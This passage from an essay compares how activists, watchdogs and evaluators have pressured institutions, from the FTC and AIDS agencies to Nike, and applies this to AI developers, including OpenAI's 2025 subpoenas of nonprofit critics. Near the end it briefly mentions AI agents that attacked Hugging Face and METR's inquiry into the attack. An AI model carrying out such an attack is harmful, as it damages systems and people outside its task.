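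Three years later, the strengthened office published an outside evaluation of the AIDS programme. ScienceBlog (1996) reports that it was carried out by a panel of more than 100 scientists and other experts, including representatives of people with HIV. The NIH was spending $1.4 billion on AIDS that year, still short of TAG's target. Congress later reduced the office's new financial power by again giving AIDS money directly to the institutes, though the office could still move a small share of it between them.

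### Sweatshop campaigns in Indonesia

The FTC and AIDS cases show changes in rules and budgets, but not how much better off consumers or patients were. Economists have come closer to measuring such benefits for factory workers.

In the early 1990s Jeff Ballinger, an American labour organiser in Jakarta, collected evidence that Indonesian factories making shoes for Nike and other brands were paying some workers less than the legal minimum wage. Neither he nor the workers he relied on needed Nike's permission. In 1992 he published a worker's pay slip in Harper's magazine and compared her wages with the price of the shoes. Newspapers and student groups took up the issue, and by the mid-1990s the brands were under pressure to make their suppliers pay more.

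Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, tested whether the campaigns raised wages. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, comparing wage growth from before to after the campaigns at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the regions and industries that activists had targeted with wage growth elsewhere. For example, if wages rose by 30% at targeted plants and 20% at similar untargeted plants, the estimated effect would be ten percentage points. The method assumes that wages in both groups would have followed the same trend without the campaigns.

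Harrison and Scorse found large increases in real wages, meaning wages after inflation. In an earlier working paper, they estimated that real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants rose by 50%. That figure combines the effects of the campaigns and a sharp increase in Indonesia's minimum wage, so the activists can't take credit for all of it.

Raising wages can lead employers to cut jobs. Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the conditions of workers?*, found that the minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as ten percentage points across manufacturing, while the campaigns had no significant effect on jobs in textiles, footwear and clothing. They suggested activism had been a "win-win", though they noted demand for these products was growing at the time. Factories can absorb higher wages more easily when orders are rising, so the same campaign might lead to job losses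 in a recession.

The 2010 article was more cautious. Harrison and Scorse still found no significant effect on employment, but investment and profits fell and smaller plants became more likely to close. The workers who lost jobs when plants closed may not have been the ones hired at expanding plants. One version of the study looked at districts with Nike, Reebok and Adidas suppliers and used data from 1990 to 1996, just before the Asian financial crisis, so it can't show whether the gains survived the crisis.

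### What Nike's own inspections achieved

Nike responded to its critics with a code of conduct for suppliers and a system of factory inspections. The inspectors could enter factories that activists could not. But Nike was checking its own supply chain, and it also wanted those suppliers to deliver cheap shoes on time.

Locke, Qin and Brause (2007), in *Does monitoring improve labor standards?*, obtained data from audits of more than 800 of Nike's suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. They concluded that monitoring alone had produced only limited results, despite Nike's considerable effort and spending. Conditions seemed to improve considerably where suppliers also got help to schedule their work better and raise quality and efficiency.

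That makes sense if poor planning causes some of the abuse. A factory that gets a late order may force its staff to work overtime whatever the code says, and recording the violation doesn't fix the schedule. But factories didn't receive the help at random, so better-run ones may have been more likely to get it. The researchers also relied on inspectors' scores, and a factory that expects a visit can hide problems.

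Distelhorst and Locke write in *Does Compliance Pay?* that early scholars hoped private monitoring could raise standards where unions and governments were weak. Later studies have found that serious labour and environmental violations persisted at privately monitored exporters.

The findings of the Indonesian and Nike studies are compatible. The first measured wages during public campaigns in one country, while the government was raising the legal minimum. The second measured how suppliers scored on a broad code in dozens of countries, many with weaker enforcement. Wages are also easier to check than rights such as the freedom to join a union. Repeated audits of an AI company may likewise find the same failure each time if the company doesn't change the deadlines or incentives that cause it.

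### The cases compared

| Case | Access | Who took it up | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early studies of the FTC, 1924–64 | Varied, from independent scholars to official reviewers | Mostly nobody | A small planning office | The office had little effect |
| Nader's students at the FTC, 1968–69 | Interviews until the chairman restricted them | Nixon, the ABA and Congress | New leaders, staff and powers | Congress restricted some powers in 1980, but many survived |
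| ACT UP and the FDA, 1988–89 | None at first, later meetings and committee seats | Fauci and the FDA | Earlier access to experimental drugs | Became formal policy in 1992 |
| TAG's review of the NIH, 1992 | Help from NIH staff | Congress and Clinton | More budget power for the Office of AIDS Research | Congress later reduced that power |
| Sweatshop campaigns in Indonesia, 1990s | Workers and their pay slips | Brands, while the government raised the minimum wage | Higher real wages | Unknown after 1996 |
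| Nike's factory monitoring, 1998–2005 | Inspectors inside more than 800 suppliers | Nike | Little from monitoring alone | Violations persisted at exporters under similar systems |

Good access did not guarantee results. Nike's inspectors had the most access of anyone in the table but achieved the least by inspection alone, while one worker's pay slip helped start an international campaign. Where investigations led to official changes, someone with authority wanted to act and often had a specific proposal to adopt. The comparison is loose because the six cases differ in almost every other way.

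These cases are also a biased sample. People remember the students' report because the FTC changed afterwards, and far fewer remember Henderson's. Successful organisations write their own histories, as TAG did, while a group whose report nobody read may leave no record. If an investigator studied only the famous cases, almost any tactic they shared would look effective, even if the forgotten groups had used it too. The facial-analysis audits are better evidence in this respect because the researchers also tested companies that the first study hadn't named.

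Nader's later projects could provide a fairer test. Time's *The U.S.'s Toughest Customer* reports that his student investigators increased from seven to 102 within a year and spread across several agencies. Someone could list every report these teams published, note what each recommended, and check how many of those changes the agencies had made five years later. This would be easier to do for AI watchdogs' work if they registered each investigation when it began, so that the list would include those that led nowhere.

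## Confrontational and cooperative approaches compared

ACT UP disrupted the FDA's headquarters for a day, while the Treatment Action Group thanked NIH staff for their help. Officials later adopted proposals from both, so a group planning to investigate an AI developer can't assume that one manner always works better. It also needs to know which decision it is making, because people use "tone" to refer to at least four.

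| Decision | Cooperative choice | Confrontational choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Neutral description | Accusation or ridicule |
| Warning | The company sees the findings before publication | The company learns of them from the press |
| Dependence | The group accepts the company's money or access | The group accepts neither |
| Pressure | The group offers advice | The group threatens a cost, such as a complaint or lost customers |

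A group can mix confrontational and cooperative choices. A calm letter to an attorney general that quotes a broken promise is both polite and adversarial, and it may worry a company more than an angry press release, because the attorney general can sue. Restrained wording also gives the company less to complain about. A group can warn the company and still be confrontational, since the company's reply may strengthen the group's case. Of these choices, readers most need to know whether the group depends on those it investigates, because they can't tell from the report's wording.

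### When a company gives in

*Private politics* is the attempt to change a company's behaviour through public pressure or cooperation instead of through a legislature, regulator or court. David Baron, an economist at Stanford, developed much of the theory. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, describe a campaign as an offer with three parts: a demand, a reward if the company accepts it, and some harm if the company refuses. The company gives in if

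π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

Here π(x₀) is the company's profit if it carries on as before, π(x_D) is its lower profit if it meets the demand, r is the reward and h is the harm. Rearranged, the condition says that the reward and the avoided harm together must be worth at least as much as the profit the company gives up:

r + h ≥ π(x₀) − π(x_D)

Suppose a group wants a hypothetical developer to let outsiders test every model before release, which would cost the developer $4 million a year. If the developer agrees, the group's praise will bring it $1 million in extra sales. If it refuses, the group's campaign will cost it $5 million. Agreeing is therefore worth $6 million before the cost of testing, so the developer agrees. If the campaign could do only $2 million of harm, agreeing would be worth $3 million and the developer would refuse.

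The developer may also doubt that the group can raise the money to carry out its threat. If it sees a 40% chance that the group can, the $6 million is worth only $2.4 million to it, and it refuses. It would need to see at least a two-in-three chance before agreeing. A small watchdog can improve its odds by carrying out its threats against other companies first, or by asking for something cheaper, such as publication of the company's whistleblowing policy, which costs almost nothing. A credible plan for controlling superhuman AI is harder to obtain, because the company may be unable to produce one however much it spends.

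The group also has to keep its promises, because a company gains nothing by conceding if the group then attacks it just as hard. Some companies refuse on principle even when conceding would be in their interest, so Baron and Diermeier give each target a probability of being responsive. A threat costs the group money only when the company refuses, and a reward only when the company accepts. In their simplest example, where rewards and threats are equally expensive, a group facing a company with a 50% chance of being responsive should promise as much reward as it threatens harm. At 75%, it should threaten three times as much harm as it promises reward. The theory therefore predicts harsher campaigns against companies that are more likely to concede, which are not necessarily the most dangerous.

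Campaigners can also increase the harm to a company by targeting the businesses it deals with. When the Rainforest Action Network wanted timber companies to stop logging old forests, it began with their customers, which had well-known brands to protect. Kinko's and Home Depot agreed to stop selling the wood. Lowe's gave in before the group ran any advertisements, and the timber company Boise Cascade followed. An AI watchdog could similarly approach the banks, hospitals or insurers that do business with a developer, though a customer with no comparable model to switch to cannot easily leave.

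Baron and Diermeier compare confrontational campaigns to extortion, because the company ends up worse off than if the activists had left it alone. The comparison is less fair when the group is asking the company to keep a promise or obey the law. Still, a watchdog should never offer silence in exchange for a donation or a contract, because that would ruin its credibility and might legally count as extortion.

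### How a confrontational group can help a cooperative one

Baron (2012) distinguishes confrontational activists, who threaten a company with a harmful campaign, from cooperative ones, who help it find benefits in changing its practices. A company may want to work with a cooperative group partly for protection from a confrontational one. After Wal-Mart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005, it gained expertise, a better reputation, and partial protection from other environmental groups.

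*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron et al., 2016) extends the idea with a model in which two companies compete to work with a cooperative group that can take only one partner. The chosen company gets an endorsement, and a confrontational group attacks the other. If the endorsement is worth $20 and an attack costs $30, a company that wins by offering $50 worth of privacy protection ends up $30 worse off, the same as if it had lost. Each company is therefore willing to offer up to $50, $30 of that to avoid the attack. If an attack would cost $45, the offers rise to $65, although the cooperative group has done nothing more.

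The researchers then had 837 people play the four roles online for small payments. Offers rose with the threat but averaged $8 to $14 less than predicted. The rise is weak support for the theory because the researchers had excluded anyone who lowered an offer when the threat rose, reasoning that these players might have misunderstood the game. They describe the experiment as a way to measure behaviour within the model, not as a test of the model.

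More surprisingly, both cooperative and confrontational players favoured the one of the two invented companies that already had a basic privacy policy. Of the cooperative players, 69% chose that company, although the offers they saw came from the same random range for both. Confrontational players who could vary their spending put about $12 into a campaign against it and about $21 into one against its rival. AI evaluators and watchdogs may also be tempted to favour a developer with a good reputation, so it is worth checking whether they hold every company to the same standard.

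About two-thirds of the cooperative players also gave money to the confrontational group, which strengthened its threat. Real donors can do this by funding both kinds of group. But if an evaluator working in a company's offices secretly helped plan a campaign against the company, the company would have good reason to throw the evaluator out. A donor that supports both kinds of group should say so, and the groups should reach their findings separately.

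Cooperating with an advocacy group also protects a company from attacks less reliably in practice than in the model. PETA, an animal rights group, worked with McDonald's for nine years and then launched a campaign against it in 2009. During those nine years, more extreme activists attacked two of the company's restaurants. OpenAI's work with METR didn't stop The Midas Project from accusing the company of breaking the law. If a company expects attacks whatever it does, it has less reason to make a generous offer to the cooperative group.

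### Evidence from real campaigns

*Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) was one of the first attempts to test such a theory on real campaigns. It compared a simple model's predictions about companies with data on environmental campaigns against US firms from 1988 to 2003. The paper studied the choice of target together with the company's response, which matters because activists don't pick companies at random. If activists prefer companies that are likely to give in, their success rate will be higher than a new group could expect against the average company.

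*What drives firm response to stakeholders*, a brief from Boston College, reports that companies have tended to respond more to groups with greater financial assets, and to requests on issues that the public seems to consider legitimate. They were also more likely to respond positively when a group targeted several companies at once. This fits the theory, since a company loses less to its rivals if they have to make the same change. It also suggests that a watchdog with one employee should look for allies before making an expensive demand.

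*Through the Mud or in the Boardroom* (Eesley, Decelles and Lenox, 2021) found that protests and boycotts were associated with more media attention, while lawsuits and shareholder votes were associated with investors seeing more risk. These links may not be causal, since activists may save lawsuits for companies that were already in trouble. Still, a group that wants to reach a developer's investors has some reason to prefer a well-supported legal complaint to a protest.

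According to strategy+business' *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics*, the same study found that a concession led to more demands only after the most extreme protests and boycotts, though executives sometimes worry that any concession will. With less confrontational tactics, an earlier concession to investors could protect a company from later contentious votes. A group that wants further concessions should therefore acknowledge the ones it gets.

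Cooperation may also produce a different kind of change. *Friend or Foe* argues that confrontation leads companies to innovate more, because managers take risks to avoid a loss. Cooperation, it argues, leads to less innovation overall but more that is truly novel, because outsiders bring new knowledge. The paper tests this with 25 years of data on 136 environmental groups and climate innovations at 500 large US companies. If it carries over to AI, a watchdog might be better at getting a company to do more safety work, and an evaluator at suggesting work the company hadn't thought of. Innovation is a poor measure of conduct, though, because a company can invent a safeguard and not use it.

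### Radical protest and public support

The *radical flank effect* is the change in a moderate group's support or bargaining power caused by a more confrontational group working for the same cause. It can be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames the whole movement for what its most extreme members do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants first read about a group whose tactics and agenda were either moderate or radical. The radical tactics included blocking traffic in the first experiment and throwing stones at employees' cars in the second. All then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

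Participants who had read about radical tactics supported the moderate group more. Its average score in the climate experiment was 73.2, compared with 69.3 among those who had read about moderate tactics. The gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. A radical agenda without radical tactics had no consistent effect. The results suggest the radical tactics made the moderate group seem less extreme, so people identified with it more.

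In the animal rights experiment, the radical group's tactics lowered its own support by 0.95 points, about four times as much as the moderate group gained. Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may favour a positive effect for the moderate group, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. In real life, people may hear about them months apart, or hear an opponent claim that they are the same group.

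*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory. It used YouGov surveys of 1,415 people in the UK, taken before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

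That second result is more useful than the overall rise, because a UN climate conference took place at the same time and could have raised support for every environmental group. But the conference could also explain the second result, since someone who began following climate news that week would probably have heard more about Just Stop Oil and also warmed to Friends of the Earth. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies, and the slight trend was toward less support.

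The best evidence against a positive effect is a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people in France. A preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies*, reports that reading about extreme protests lowered support for the protesters, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies, and did not raise support for a more moderate group. The experiment compared four kinds of protest and a control group, so each condition would have had about 1,600 people if they were divided evenly. A sample that size would very probably have detected a gain as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the different result. The difference may come from the country, the protests described or how participants learned about the moderate group.

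Smaller studies also have mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found that a radical flank raised support for moderates in an experiment with 485 people about a British university's catering. In a second experiment, with 455 people and an American anti-fracking movement, it lowered support for the radicals instead. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, in which extreme protest hurt the protesters' image but not support for the wider cause. The evidence that radical groups lose support is much more consistent than the evidence that moderates gain any.

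The survey responses measured in these studies are also far removed from decisions inside an AI company, whose managers may care more about large customers, investors and regulators than about public opinion. Public opinion can matter a great deal when a legislature is considering a bill or users can easily switch to another chatbot, but surveys can't show whether a company ran a safety test. To find that out, an investigator has to compare what the company did before and after a campaign, as the economists who studied Indonesian factories did with wages. The radical groups in the experiments threw stones or blocked roads, and the public may not see a watchdog that publishes a harsh report as radical at all.

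### Protesters and evaluators in AI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, and published a short model card in April. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, accused Google of breaking its transparency promises from the Seoul AI summit. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June, and in August released an open letter, signed by 60 UK parliamentarians, asking the company to be clearer about when it would publish its safety evaluations. The letter was polite, but it put political pressure on Google, and PauseAI didn't depend on the company.

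The protest can't have caused Google to publish the April card, which came first. Google's practice seems to have improved, though not reliably, as the Deep Think update showed. The protest may have had some influence on later releases, but journalists and regulators were asking for the same documents as PauseAI.

PauseAI at least asked for something Google could do. In August 2026 more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has an office. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reports that police arrested 13 of them after two hours. The organisers, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT, called on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". That may be a sensible campaign message, but it gives OpenAI no specific demand to accept, so the model in which a company weighs harm against concession hardly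 applies.

Evaluators who work with companies can see evidence that protesters cannot, such as the written reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But METR could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate as part of its inquiry into the attack, while any outsider was free to raise that question.

The attack on Hugging Face explains the agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November 2026 much better than a radical flank effect does. After the attack, even people who had never heard of the protesters needed outside reassurance. Anthropic had also made its pledge first, which put competitive pressure on OpenAI. Protesters and watchdogs had certainly made OpenAI's position less comfortable. A memo in which its managers discussed the evaluators as protection from activists would be good evidence for a radical flank effect, but no such memo is public.

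#### What each approach risks

A company can shut out a confrontational group by ignoring its questions, closing its accounts or leaving it out of meetings where others see drafts. The effect depends on the evidence the group uses. A watchdog that compares public documents can work almost as well without the company's goodwill, but an evaluator that needs access to an unreleased model can't work at all. Exclusion can also make the group's reports less accurate, because nobody at the company will point out mistakes before publication.

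A cooperative group may censor itself because it wants companies to keep inviting it in. METR admitted that this concern affected its Hugging Face report. Such admissions are rare, and they help because readers otherwise see only the final wording. A group can make self-censorship easier to judge by keeping its first draft and recording which changes the company requested, which ones the group accepted, and why. Before it becomes attached to its access, it can also decide what would make it end the cooperation.

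*Capture* goes further than self-censorship. A group comes to share the outlook of the company it is supposed to check, perhaps because its staff spend their days with the company's engineers or hope to work there, and some criticisms no longer occur to them. Some ACT UP members feared that their treatment specialists had grown too close to officials in this way. Possible signs of capture in an AI evaluator include staff moving to the developer, a long run of reports without an unwelcome finding, and no record of refusing an assignment. None of these proves capture, since the developer may have done good work.

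Confrontational and cooperative work can be easier to protect in separate organisations. A watchdog can demand that a company publish an assessment, and an evaluator can then judge its quality. Each time an organisation that did both found a fault, it would have to decide whether the fault was worth losing its access to the company over.

### How OpenAI answered its critics

Companies can also target the groups themselves. Baron and Diermeier list three ways for a company to reduce the supply of activism: weaken public support for it, make it more expensive, or restrain what activists may do. OpenAI's critics accused it of trying something similar in 2025, while it was seeking approval for its restructuring and California was debating SB 53.

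OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence or testify, were part of OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk. The groups called them overly broad and a form of intimidation.

Nathan Calvin of Encode was sitting down to dinner at home with his wife when a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena from OpenAI, according to his account, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces. Calvin said that OpenAI had asked for all his private communications about SB 53, and that he waited to speak up until the governor had signed the bill so as not to distract from it. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that a man delivered a subpoena to the home of Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's only employee,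 on the evening of 19 August. The San Francisco Foundation also received a subpoena, after leading the petition that asked California's attorney general to act on OpenAI's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, and OpenAI wanted to find out about possible conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He described the subpoenas as a way to preserve evidence and said using a sheriff's deputy to deliver one was standard procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on how to harmonise the bill with other standards.

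OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask some of these questions. Musk runs a rival company, and if he had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, that could have mattered in his lawsuit. Encode had also chosen to file a brief in the case. But a request limited to documents about Musk's money and his contacts with the group would have covered that. The breadth of the demands supports the groups' complaint better than the deputy's visit does, because it is hard to see why OpenAI needed every message about a state bill or, in Johnston's case, The Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers.

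Johnston dismissed the idea that he was working for Musk. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* quotes him as saying that his group had called Musk's management of xAI so bad that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". He also said insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news about the subpoena, and suggested that making a group uninsurable could be another way to constrain its speech. There is no public proof that OpenAI intended this, but the effect on a one-person organisation would be much the same whether or not it did.

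#### The lobbying complaint

OpenAI tried to subpoena the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which had supported a California bill that could have obstructed the company's restructuring. It later complained about CANI, in summer 2025, to the Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying rules. Reyner (2025) reports that OpenAI accused CANI of breaking those rules and of having hidden ties to Musk.

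The complaint is easier to defend than the broadest subpoenas because it asked a public body to decide whether CANI had broken a specific law. The Midas Project does the same when it complains about OpenAI. The public has an interest in knowing who pays for lobbying, whether the lobbyists want stricter AI laws or, like Build American AI, oppose them. However, ties to a rival would not make CANI's arguments about the bill wrong.

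#### What the company gained

The subpoenas did not stop the groups' main work. SB 53 became law, and The Midas Project went on to accuse OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, but only after the attorneys general negotiated its terms. Meanwhile, the company received weeks of bad press. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among several things that unsettled nonprofit leaders about the new organisation. However, the groups that spoke out may be the most resilient ones, and these stories would not include a smaller group that quietly dropped a project to avoid legal bills.

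### Preparing for a legal challenge

A group that investigates wealthy companies should assume that the companies' lawyers may one day ask for its files. Most of the useful precautions are cheap if the group takes them before its first major report.

The group should have a written rule for how long it keeps each kind of document, and follow it. It should store source files separately from donor records and ordinary correspondence, so that a demand for one doesn't expose the others. Once a lawsuit or subpoena seems likely, it must stop routinely deleting anything relevant, because a court can punish it for destroying evidence. Staff should keep work off their personal accounts, which lawyers may otherwise want to search.

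A group that publishes a list of its large donors can quickly answer a question like OpenAI's about funding from Musk. The list should include money from rivals of the companies the group investigates, and from those rivals' owners. Some donors have good reasons for privacy, such as a job at a developer, so a group may prefer to name only those who give more than a published amount. It could still state that no anonymous donor is a competitor. Disclosure won't necessarily prevent a subpoena, but it makes a broad one harder to justify.

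Johnston's experience is a good argument for buying insurance early, because insurers may refuse a group that is already in the news. The group should ask whether the policy covers its published reports and whether it pays for a lawyer to answer a subpoena when the group itself has not been sued. A policy that covers only lawsuits might not have helped in 2025.

A group needs a lawyer it can call the day it receives a subpoena. The recipient of a federal subpoena for documents usually has no more than 14 days to object in writing, and can ask a judge to cancel or narrow a demand that imposes an undue burden. The constitutional right to free association may also help. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that this right can protect a political campaign's internal messages from an opponent's lawyers. A judge may still order a group to reveal facts central to a case, such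 as whether one of the parties paid it.
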